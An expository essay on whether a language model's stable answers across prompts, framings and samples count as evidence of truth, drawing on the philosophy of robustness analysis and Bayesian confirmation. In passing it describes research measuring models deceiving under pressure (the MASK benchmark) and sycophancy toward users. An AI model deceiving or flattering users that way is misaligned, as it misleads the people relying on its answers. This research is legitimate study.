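# Does Robustness Across Prompts and Framings Show That a Model's Answer Is True?

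## Prompts, framings and stable answers

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People can ask it the same question in many ways, such as on its own, as a multiple-choice item, in formal or casual wording, or after a page of unrelated material. The answers do not always match, but when they do, users and researchers often treat the agreement as a sign that the answer is true.

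A *framing* is the wording, order, context or stated point of view used to ask a model a question. Framings are *equivalent* when the question and the relevant information are the same in each, so that one answer is correct for all of them. A *stable answer* is one the model gives under all or nearly all of the framings tried.

Magnesium is the lightest of the widely used structural metals, with about two-thirds the density of aluminium. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that, when asked which of these metals is lightest, answered aluminium and gave the same answer in all 15 further samples.

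### What a stable answer might show

Those sixteen matching answers bear on four different conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

At a minimum, a stable answer shows that the output was not a sampling accident. Models generate text partly at random, so one strange answer may be a fluke, but the same answer in sixteen out of sixteen samples is not.

We need more evidence to conclude that the model is disposed to give this answer, because that is a claim about what it would output in untested conditions, such as another wording or a longer conversation. Repeating one prompt is weak evidence about those conditions. Some philosophers think that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains in asking whether AI agents can have beliefs. On this view, a tendency to output the word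 "aluminium" would be only part of a belief that aluminium is lightest. The model should also, for instance, pick aluminium when asked to design the lightest possible frame.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, a match between statement and fact, from honesty, a match between statement and belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the difference. It uses a neutral prompt to elicit the model's belief, checks that the belief is consistent, and then applies a second prompt that pressures the model to deceive. It assesses honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. A model that answered aluminium throughout would be rated honest but inaccurate. The consistency check serves only to establish the belief, and it could not do even that for a model trained to repeat a falsehood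 under both neutral and pressured prompts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, adds that honesty has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model assesses as true.

The remaining conclusion, that the answer is true, is about metals rather than the model. In the aluminium case, the output was not an accident, the model was disposed to give it (at least under that prompt), and the answer may well have been honest, but it was wrong because magnesium is lighter.

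### How wording affects the answer

A model generates an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) uses the standard notation for this, in which a prompt *x* induces a distribution P(*Y* | *x*) over possible outputs *Y* and an answer is a sample from that distribution.

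A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero the model always takes the most probable token. At 0.5, the value Tan and colleagues used, each probability is squared and the results rescaled, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose a model gives aluminium 80% and magnesium 20%, and the choice comes down to a single token. At temperature 0.5 it would pick aluminium 94% of the time, and 15 draws would all be aluminium about 40% of the time. So the samples can all agree even when the model gives another answer a substantial probability.

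Because *x* is the entire prompt, any change to the prompt produces a new distribution. The difference is often too small to matter, but sometimes it makes a different answer the most likely one. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one set of factual questions, placing a false statement in the context cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements in the context also lowered accuracy, though by less, and so did the model's own earlier answer.

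### Ways to vary the question

The smallest variation is resampling, which means sending the identical prompt again. The share of samples that agree on an answer is the model's *self-consistency*. Every sample comes from the same distribution, so resampling can show that an answer was an unlucky draw but not that the wording affected it.

A tester can also reorder the options in a multiple-choice question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example from Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, about a pregnant woman who has fever and joint pain and is tested for Lyme disease. On a single run, Llama3-8B and its instruction-trained version made the same mistake. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B's answer varied, but the instruction-trained version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

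Paraphrasing is meant to change a question's wording but keep its meaning, and it can have large effects on a model's answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, differed by 45 points, and other work covering 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking. But paraphrases don't always keep the meaning. Wu and colleagues note that testers usually have another language model write the paraphrases, and that it can alter the question without anyone noticing. For example, "is magnesium lighter than aluminium" might become "is aluminium lighter than magnesium", which has the same words in a different order. A model that changes its answer after such a paraphrase may be correct both times.

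Their own method leaves the question unchanged and puts a sentence on the same topic in front of it. This sentence neither helps with the answer nor simply restates the question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they say that artists may release an EP in any year of their career. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used strings of made-up words instead, and found that average accuracy hardly changed because shifts in both directions on individual questions cancelled out. Its measure of instability on single questions reached 13.6%. Some newer models were more stable. Among those run without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 was the most stable, with 2.4% instability on a test of short factual questions, where its accuracy was 50%.

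A tester can also change the stated point of view, as studies of sycophancy (a model's tendency to go along with its user) do. In one test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the user pushes back after the first answer with a remark such as "I think it's...". In another, the user describes their background and core beliefs before asking which of two stances the model supports. A user's opinion sometimes carries real information, and then the two framings are not equivalent.

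Translating a prompt replaces every word and probably also changes which parts of the training text most affect the answer. A mistake common on English-language blogs might be rare in Hindi text. Like paraphrasing, translation can change the prompt's meaning, and the risk is greater when a term has no exact counterpart.

Asking a second model changes the network and at least some of the training, while every other variation keeps both the same. The training may still overlap, since two companies may have trained on many of the same web pages. Of these checks, asking a second model comes closest to what philosophers of science call *triangulation*, which means testing a claim with several methods whose likely errors have different sources.

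All of this assumes that the question has a correct answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) notes that earlier studies found answer order, labels and paraphrase could strongly affect models' responses to survey questions about politics and values, which makes it hard to read those responses as stable traits of the model. Stable responses would have been evidence of a disposition, but there would still have been no correct answers to check them against.

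### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

Stability and correctness can combine in four ways. For the metals question they look like this:

| | Right on the first wording | Wrong on the first wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Magnesium under every framing | Aluminium under every framing |
| Unstable | Magnesium first, other metals under other framings | Aluminium first, other metals under other framings |

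Ganesh and colleagues count an answer as stable when two randomly chosen versions of the prompt give the same choice at least 80% of the time. A stable answer that is false is a *persistent error*. When an answer is unstable, whether the model gets it right may well depend on the wording it starts from, so they group unstable right and wrong answers together as "randomness" and hold that both deserve equal caution.

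Sorting answers like this changes how we interpret a test score. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35% on Med-HALT, and each model's score varied by less than half a point across orderings of the options. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on about 60% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Wu and colleagues sort questions into all four combinations of stability and correctness, which they call mastered (stable, right), biased (stable, wrong), brittle (unstable, right) and unlearned (unstable, wrong). They average each question's results over 16 models and split the questions at the median for each measure. The models therefore answered a "mastered" question more accurately and consistently than a typical one, but some models may still have got it wrong.

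Researchers use terms for errors inconsistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "semantic illusion" for an error that an equivalent phrasing corrects and "confabulation" for one that recurs whatever the phrasing. Ganesh and colleagues note that other researchers use "confabulation" for random guesses that sound plausible, which is nearly the reverse. The distinction is still useful, because if some rewording gets the model to answer "magnesium", the model could already produce the right answer without new training or extra information.

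### What stability is worth as evidence

The standard measure of the strength of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose right answers stay the same across ten rewordings 90% of the time, and wrong answers do so 30% of the time. The ratio is then 3, so if the odds that an answer is right were even, seeing it stay the same raises them to 3 to 1.

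Right answers tend to be stable, but the strength of stability as evidence also depends on how often wrong answers survive rewording. If wrong answers also survived 90% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the rewordings would provide no evidence about whether an answer is right. For aluminium, the survival rate of wrong answers may be high. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake on blogs and in informal articles, and suggest that such text may have entered the training data, though they had no access to the data to confirm it.

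### Where the idea comes from

The idea that agreement points to truth is much older than language models. In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce criticised Descartes for making philosophy depend on a single thread of inference. Peirce proposed that reasoning should instead resemble a cable, an image Haack (2020) takes up in *From the Chain to the Cable*. A chain of reasoning fails if its weakest link does, but a cable can hold even though each fibre is slender, as long as the fibres are many and "intimately connected".

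The modern discussion starts in ecology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) estimated that a faithful model of interacting populations might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, and every simplification is false somewhere. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently, and trusting the results they agree on. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, he showed that three different models all predict that species in uncertain environments will evolve broad niches, meaning that they use a wide range of conditions.

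He also gave a result that fails the test because it depends on a detail of the model. In the standard equation for population growth, d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*, where *x* is the population, *r* its rate of increase and *K* the number the environment can support, one can derive that a high *r* leads to a smaller average population. If we subtract a term *px* for outside predation, the conclusion can reverse, because the population now settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with *r*. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, the phrase about lies echoes old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, and Levins never meant his method to guarantee truth.

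Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, saw the same pattern in measurement, perception and modelling across the sciences, and called it *robustness analysis*. The procedure is to reach a result by several independent means, look for what stays the same, find out how far it holds and what it depends on, and explain where it breaks down. He supported it with simple arithmetic. If each step of an argument has probability *p* of failing, a chain of *m* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so ten steps with a 10% risk each succeed only 35% of the time. But three independent routes to a conclusion, each with a 10% risk of failing, all fail only one time in a thousand.

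That calculation depends on independence, as Wimsatt knew. He called the result of wrongly assuming independence "illusory robustness", and his main example was group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some whole groups over others. Biologists both friendly and hostile to the idea had built twelve mathematical models, and almost all of them implied that group selection rarely matters. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found group selection strong enough to overwhelm selection on individuals. When Wade re-examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, all unfavourable to group selection, and every model made at least three of them.

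Philosophers have since become even warier of Levins's slogan. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, report wide agreement that robustness alone is not the strong evidence he suggested, or is so only under very strict conditions. They imagine that one result of a model of neighbourhood segregation holds however far its simulated residents can see. That supports a conclusion about real cities only if there is reason to think that a correct model of those cities is among the versions tried. Rewording a question for one language model is much like changing how far the residents can see. The network and its training data stay fixed, so any influence from blog posts about aluminium is present for every wording.

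## How much agreement between framings should raise confidence

If a model gives the same answer under five framings, we can multiply by the likelihood ratio of one agreement again for each further agreement only under a condition that philosophers of science have stated exactly. Different framings of a question to one model usually violate that condition.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe the ideal case with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts bear directly on which others. Arrows run from a hypothesis H to two consequences it makes more likely, and from each consequence to a piece of evidence for it, E1 or E2. Each piece of evidence also depends on assumptions about the instrument that produced it. In the ideal case, the two instruments share no doubtful assumption, so the only path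 from E1 to E2 runs through H.

It follows that E1 and E2 have *conditional independence*: once it is fixed whether H is true, learning E1 does not change the probability of E2. In symbols,

P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H),

and the same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the combined evidence, which is the product of the two separate ratios. If each piece of evidence multiplies the odds on H by 4, the two together multiply them by 16.

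Evidence can meet this condition without being independent in the ordinary sense. Stegenga and Menon give the example of newspaper and radio reports of the same baseball game. The reports will usually match, so you can predict one from the other. But if each outlet sent its own reporter, one report doesn't help someone who already knows the score predict the other. If the newspaper had copied the radio report, any mistake on the radio would also appear in print, and the newspaper report would add no evidence about the score.

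The equation for "not H" is harder to satisfy. Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* objects that even textbook robustness arguments in science don't satisfy it. Stegenga and Menon also think scientists may seldom be able to know that both equations hold. When both hold, two supportive pieces of evidence always support H more than either does alone, but the gain may be small.

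### How different methods can share a mistake

Scientists usually look for methods that use different materials, instruments or theories, since these differences are easier to recognise than conditional independence. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence. They argue that it does not guarantee conditional independence, and it can itself be hard to establish.

Stegenga and Menon's main example is the mesosome, a new structure that cell biologists reported inside *Bacillus* bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Fitz-James, who named mesosomes in 1960, had preserved the bacteria in several ways and seen the structure under both light and electron microscopes. He also claimed to have seen it in living bacteria with a special stain, and he argued from this agreement that mesosomes were real. Biochemists later purified mesosomes and tested them in several species, and work on their function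 continued into the 1970s. Most scientists eventually decided that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because of new methods of preserving bacteria. According to Stegenga and Menon, the original methods had shared a technique for preparing samples. If that technique created the structure, both kinds of microscope would show it.

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, describes another way methods can become dependent. Scientists often calibrate a new technique against an existing one, so the two may agree because scientists adjusted the new one to match the old.

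A shared step weakens an argument but does not make its conclusion false. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless pneumococcus bacteria virulent. These included its chemical composition, molecular weight and response to various enzymes. But all six analyses relied on the same purification method, and critics pointed out that up to 5% protein could have remained undetected. That was a sound objection to the evidence, even though the substance did turn out to be DNA.

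When a tester rewords a question for one language model, the shared step is the model's training.

### When two supporting clues count against a claim

Evidence can fail the condition even when the methods have nothing in common. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half of a detective's suspects are from La Jolla. The murderer left behind a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. For the other suspects, both figures are 40%. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%.

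But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so together the two clues lower the probability to one in three. The hair test and the blood test share no substantial assumptions, so the dependence comes entirely from how the features are distributed among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and do not suggest such reversals are common.

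### What a fixed view does to the calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each framing returns a certain answer with probability 0.8 if the answer is true and 0.2 if it is false. One framing that returns the answer then gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the framings are conditionally independent, five that return it give a combined ratio of 4^5 = 1,024, which would raise someone's confidence in the answer from 50% to 99.9%.

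Now suppose that the model's answer is sometimes fixed, so that every framing produces it. If the answer is true, it has a 0.7 probability of being fixed, and if it isn't fixed, each framing produces it with probability 1/3. If the answer is false, these probabilities are 0.1 and 1/9.

The probability that a single framing produces the answer is still 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8 if the answer is true and 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2 if it is false. But the probability of five agreements is now 0.7 + 0.3 × (1/3)^5, or about 0.701, if the answer is true, and 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^5, or barely above 0.1, if it is false. The ratio is about 7, so confidence rises only to 0.875.

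| Framings that agree | Ratio if independent | Confidence from even odds | Ratio with fixed views | Confidence from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.800 | 4.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.941 | 6.60 | 0.868 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.985 | 7.02 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.996 | 7.03 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 7.01 | 0.875 |

The fifth agreement lowers the ratio very slightly, although on its own it would have multiplied the odds by 4. This is a weak version of the La Jolla reversal. After four agreements, luck still accounts for a small part of the total probability, and that part is larger if the answer is true than if it is false. The fifth agreement removes most of that part.

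To find the general limit, let *a* be the probability that the model always gives the answer if it is true, and *b* the same probability if it is false. Let *s* and *t* be the corresponding chances that a model without a fixed view gives the answer under one framing. The likelihood ratio of *k* agreements is then

[*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*^*k*] / [*b* + (1 − *b*)*t*^*k*].

Since *s* and *t* are below 1, *s*^*k* and *t*^*k* shrink towards zero as *k* grows, and the ratio approaches *a*/*b*, which here is 0.7/0.1 = 7. The ratio can grow without limit only if *b* is zero, which would mean that none of the model's false answers persist under every framing.

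So the limit depends heavily on how common persistent errors are. If we reduce *b* to 0.01 and keep the other numbers the same, five agreements give a ratio of about 70 and a confidence of 0.986. If *b* is 0.5, as it might be on a topic with a popular misconception, the ratio levels off at 1.4 and confidence at 0.58, however many framings the tester tries.

Testers can look for this kind of dependence with questions whose answers they know. If five framings were independent and each returned the true answer 80% of the time, all five would return it for only about 33% of questions (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In the fixed-view example, all five return it for 70%. When all the framings return the true answer far more often than their individual rates predict, they are not independent.

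### When one dissent is better than none

Suppose that four of the five framings return the answer and one does not. The model then cannot have a fixed view in favour of the answer, so the likelihood ratio is (0.3/0.9) × 3^4 × (2/3)/(8/9), or 20.25. Confidence is 0.953, higher than after five agreements.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues show in *Too good to be true* (2016) that when a systemic failure is possible, confidence in a hypothesis can fall as the evidence for it becomes more unanimous. The University of Adelaide's announcement of the work, *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), cites an ancient Jewish law under which judges could not convict a suspect of a capital crime if they all voted guilty.

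In the language-model example, the reversal depends on the numbers. A model without a fixed view was still three times as likely to give the answer if it was true as if it was false, so the four agreements were evidence for the answer. If such a model were equally likely to give the answer in either case, the same four-to-one split would have a ratio of 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, and would count against the answer. A tester would need to measure these rates before treating a dissent as evidence for the answer.

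### The effective number of votes

Another way to describe dependence is to ask how many independent votes would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Let *r* be the correlation between any two votes being correct, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. The *effective number of votes* is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for groups of similar people, such as members of one household. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated samples from one model. If each vote is correct with probability *p*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the number of correct votes is the sum of *k* such variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rp*(1 − *p*) each, which comes to *kp*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the share of correct votes,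 which is the same as for *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes.

As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, and it reaches half that value by about the 1/*r*-th vote. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of samples is worth more than ten independent ones. The tenth sample adds about 0.25 of a vote, and the hundredth adds less than 0.01.

Measured correlations are much higher than 0.1. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models from 2024 on school-level mathematics problems and found correlations between about 0.45 and 0.59. At those correlations, 32 samples were worth only 1.7 to 2.1 independent votes. The samples are correlated because some problems are easy for a model and others are hard, so if one sample is right, the others probably are too.

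Changing the prompt helped a little. Yu and colleagues wrote eight prompts with different structures for each task, such as one that asks for algebra and another that asks for an estimate. Using these instead of repeating one prompt lowered the correlation in 55 of the 60 combinations of five models and 12 benchmarks. The average reduction was 16%, which added about 0.29 of an effective vote. The resulting changes in accuracy were small, and some were negative. In one exception the correlation rose by 90%, because the smallest model was doing no better than chance on a test with two options and the varied prompts pushed it towards option B.

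The same formula applies to panels of different models, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a new prompt adds less to such a panel than a new model family does.

Bay and Yearick stress that the formula is exact only for estimating how often a model is right. It does not give the likelihood ratio of a unanimous answer. In the fixed-view example, the correlation between framings is 0.58 if the answer is true and 0.44 if it is false, so by the formula five framings count as 1.5 or 1.8 independent votes, respectively. Measured by their likelihood ratio, they count as about 1.4 independent agreements, since 4^1.4 is about 7. The two measures are close here but can differ widely with other numbers.

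### Majority votes

When framings disagree, a user might take the majority answer. The classic argument for doing so is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when an odd number of voters choose between two options, and each is independently right with the same probability above one half. A larger group is then more likely to reach the right decision by majority vote, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right 2% of the time.

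The theorem assumes that votes are independent, which secret ballots alone don't ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still share evidence, concepts and distractions, which makes their votes correlated. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors often share a body of evidence rather than direct access to the truth. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them.

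One possible repair is to hold the common causes fixed. Jurors' votes may well be independent given a particular body of evidence, but the competence assumption then fails, because each juror is more likely to be wrong than right when the evidence is misleading. If we assume only that jurors are competent more often than not, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 1 because, as the encyclopedia puts it, "the group cannot beat the facts." If the evidence points the right way in 80% of trials and the wrong way in the rest, a jury of a million would be right 80% of the time.

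Repeated samples from a language model behave in much the same way. For a given question and prompt, the samples are independent draws, but on some questions the model's most common answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick show that, as samples are added, the accuracy of voting settles at the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. On the other questions, more samples make a wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

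The results from Yu and colleagues show how inaccurate predictions can be when they assume that samples are independent. Under that assumption, a majority of 32 samples from Qwen2.5-7B should have been right on 100.0% of the mathematics problems, but it was right on 81.9%. Mistral-7B was right less than half the time on single samples, so voting should have cut its accuracy to 20.6%, but the actual figure was 42.4%.

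Voting across framings can do better than voting across samples of one prompt, because the model's most common answer may vary with the framing. Suppose the correct answer to a question is magnesium. If the usual wording favours aluminium but most other wordings favour magnesium, voting across wordings corrects the error, but it cannot do so if every wording favours aluminium.

### When repeating one source confirms more

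Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proved that two independent sources are not always worth more than the same source consulted twice. In their model, an instrument tests a consequence of the hypothesis, such as a symptom of a disease. The instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the facts are.

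In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts at 50%. The consequence has a 90% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report at random 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, while two from separate instruments of the same kind raise it to only 77%.

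This happens because repeated reports are also evidence about whether the instrument is reliable. A randomiser would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so two of them raise the probability that a single instrument is reliable from 0.2 to 0.76. If the reports come from two separate instruments, the probability rises to only 0.46 for each. For two reports on the same consequence, one instrument is better whenever the chance that it is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that a randomiser gives a negative report, is more than 0.5. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

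Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find it strange to assume that an unreliable source produces each report independently of its earlier ones. They treat it instead as biased in one direction, so it gives the same report whatever the facts are. A second report from the same source on the same consequence then adds nothing. With Bovens and Hartmann's numbers, the probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.65 when one source repeats its report, but still rises to 0.77 with two independent sources.

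Language models can be unreliable in both ways. A model that guesses when it has no information resembles the randomiser, while one with a fixed false view resembles the biased source. Bovens and Hartmann's result is therefore a reason to repeat a question when guessing is the main worry, because repetition is an easy way to expose guessing, but the result does not help with persistent errors.

Varied evidence can still do worse in Claveau and Grenier's model when the reports concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In one example, the source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each consequence holds only 33% of the time even if the hypothesis is true. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source, on a different consequence, lowers it to 0.67, because two unlikely findings suggest that the source is biased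 towards positive reports. A chatbot that agrees with a surprising claim and then with each of its unlikely consequences would deserve similar suspicion. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, which also allows reliable instruments to make random errors, finds that varied evidence does worse in a considerably smaller range of cases.

### When another framing is worth asking

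Another framing can change a conclusion only if it might produce a different answer. In the fixed-view example, after four agreements the fifth framing has a 99.7% chance of agreeing too, so we can expect to learn almost nothing from it.

The first few framings add the most evidence because they make chance agreement unlikely. If the answer is false, the model gives it under the first framing with probability 0.2, of which 0.1 comes from a fixed view and 0.1 from chance. After two agreements, chance contributes only 0.011, while the fixed view still contributes 0.1. When fixed false views are rarer, extra framings stay useful for longer. With *b* at 0.01, the ratio rises from 6.7 after one agreement to 33 after two and 63 after three, then levels off near 70.

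Yu and colleagues propose a rule for how many samples to take for a majority vote. They estimate the correlation from four samples per question, then find when one more sample would add less than 0.025 of an effective vote. In their tests, the rule gave four to ten samples. Votes of that size were 96% to 103% as accurate as votes with 32 samples and used 25% to 44% of the computation. The rule sets one number of samples for a given model and task, so it saves computation but doesn't identify the questions on which the vote is wrong.

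Once luck is an unlikely explanation, another framing helps mainly if it is more likely to overturn a false fixed view than a true one. For the metals question, a tester could ask the model to write down each metal's density before answering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this overturns half of the model's false fixed views and none of its true ones. The limit *a*/*b* would double from 7 to 14, and confidence in an answer that survived could reach 0.933. Ordinary paraphrases could not raise it above 0.875, however many the tester tried.

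## Which checks rule out which explanations of a stable answer

Before trying another framing, a tester should ask why the model might keep giving the same answer, and which of those reasons would lead to a different answer under the new framing. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, bases a general account of robustness on this idea, holding that detecting a result in a new way supports a hypothesis when it rules out a rival explanation that earlier detections did not.

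### The case of Brownian motion

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown put pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* in water and saw through his microscope that they kept moving. He first ruled out currents and evaporation as the cause. The grains were unusually large and cylindrical, so he suspected that the motion was peculiar to them, but pollen from other plants moved too. The cause could still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in all living matter. Brown then tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and they also moved.

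Over the following decades, physicists changed the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way they suspended the particles. The motion persisted, although it varied with the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. In 1905, Einstein explained it as the effect of moving molecules in the liquid. Jean Perrin later reviewed the experiments and concluded that the cause had to be in the liquid itself, since the experiments had ruled out the particles and everything external.

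Many of these experiments were nearly identical. Brown's tests on different kinds of pollen shared the water, the lighting and the method of suspension, so a fault in any of these could have misled him every time. The tests were also not conditionally independent, because if a vital force had caused the motion, seeing it in one kind of pollen would have made it more likely in the next. Schupbach argues that the tests were still diverse in the way that mattered, because they differed in the respect that a rival explanation depended on.

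### Five conditions for a useful check

Let H be the explanation that molecules in the liquid move the particles, and H′ the explanation that pollen has a drive of its own. Schupbach gives five conditions under which a new detection supports H:

1. Scientists have already detected the result in some way. Brown had seen pollen move in water.
2. H and H′ would each explain those detections.
3. H and H′ compete. Either they cannot both be true, or accepting H′ leaves H with nothing to explain.
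4. A further test would separate them, because H strongly explains detecting the result and H′ strongly explains not detecting it. Mineral powder should move if molecules are pushing it, but not if the motion comes from a drive in pollen.
5. The test detects the result. The powder moves.

Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis *h* explains evidence *e* by

[P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)] / [P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*)],

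which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when *h* makes *e* certain. The fourth condition requires values close to 1. Together with the second, it implies that the new detection is almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true.

The third condition allows for rival explanations that can both be true. Pollen could move itself and molecules could also push it, but once one of these explains the motion, the motion gives no reason to believe in the other.

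### How much an exclusion is worth

Suppose that after the pollen experiments, a scientist gives the molecular explanation a probability of 50%, the pollen drive 30%, and all other explanations 20%. These numbers are invented, and we assume that at most one explanation is true. When the mineral powder moves, the probability of the pollen drive drops to about zero. If the other explanations also predicted the movement, we divide the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.7, which raises the molecular explanation to 71% and the others to 29%.

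If the scientist had given the pollen drive a probability of only 2%, excluding it would have raised the probability of the molecular explanation from 50% to 51%. In Schupbach's analysis, the gain depends on how plausible the rival was initially and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. A check that excludes an explanation already thought very unlikely therefore adds almost no support, even if it looks very different from the earlier checks.

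The surviving rivals also become more probable. In the example, the odds between the molecular explanation and the others were still 5 to 2 after the powder moved. Only a test on which they make different predictions can change those odds.

Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects that the fourth condition is too strong. Lehtinen argues that if H makes the new detection almost certain, scientists must already expect the change to make no difference, so they learn very little. The objection is fair if H leaves open whether the change matters, as a hypothesis about a complicated model may. In the pollen example, though, the scientist is unsure about H itself and gives movement in mineral powder an overall probability of 70%, so seeing it is informative. H doesn't need to make the detection almost certain anyway, because it gains support whenever it makes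 the detection more likely than it was overall.

### Whether agreement among models is evidence

Brown could observe his particles, but someone who compares mathematical models has only calculations. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that agreement among models is therefore not empirical evidence. Agreement guarantees that a result is true only when at least one of the models is known to be true, but Levins meant his method for models that are all known to be false.

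Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, replies with an example from ecology. The simplest model of predators and prey has two equations:

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *V* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. The prey grow at rate *r* and the predators die at rate *m*, while *a* and *b* describe how fast predators catch prey and turn them into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, *P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/(*ab*), so the ratio of predators to prey is *rb*/*m*. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio falls and the prey do better relative to their predators.

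In this model the two populations rise and fall forever. If we add a limit *K* on the number of prey the environment can support, the endless cycles disappear. The ratio of predators to prey becomes *r*(*abK* − *m*)/(*aKm*), and a pesticide still lowers it. Weisberg reports that the effect also holds when the model includes a limit on how much each predator can eat.

Weisberg concludes from the comparison that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey if the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. He agrees with Orzack and Sober that comparing models does not confirm this conditional statement. Its support comes from earlier evidence that mathematics of this kind can represent real populations, which he calls "low-level confirmation". To apply the statement to the fish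 in a particular sea, a biologist must also show that those populations have the structure described and that nothing else interferes.

In *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* (2015), Lehtinen accepts that robustness creates no new data but argues that it can show which of a model's assumptions the existing data support. The paper uses climate models as an example. Scientists can compare a model's past temperatures with measurements, but they cannot yet check its forecasts this way. Success with past temperatures supports the forecast only if both depend on the same parts of the model. If both results hold when scientists replace other parts, such as the treatment of clouds, this may show that both come from the assumptions about greenhouse gases.

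This matters because the models also made errors. Those in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change simulated Arctic summer sea ice melting more slowly than it did. If the temperature forecast depended on the parts responsible for that error, the error would count against the forecast too. Lehtinen states that agreement among several models does not by itself confirm their forecast.

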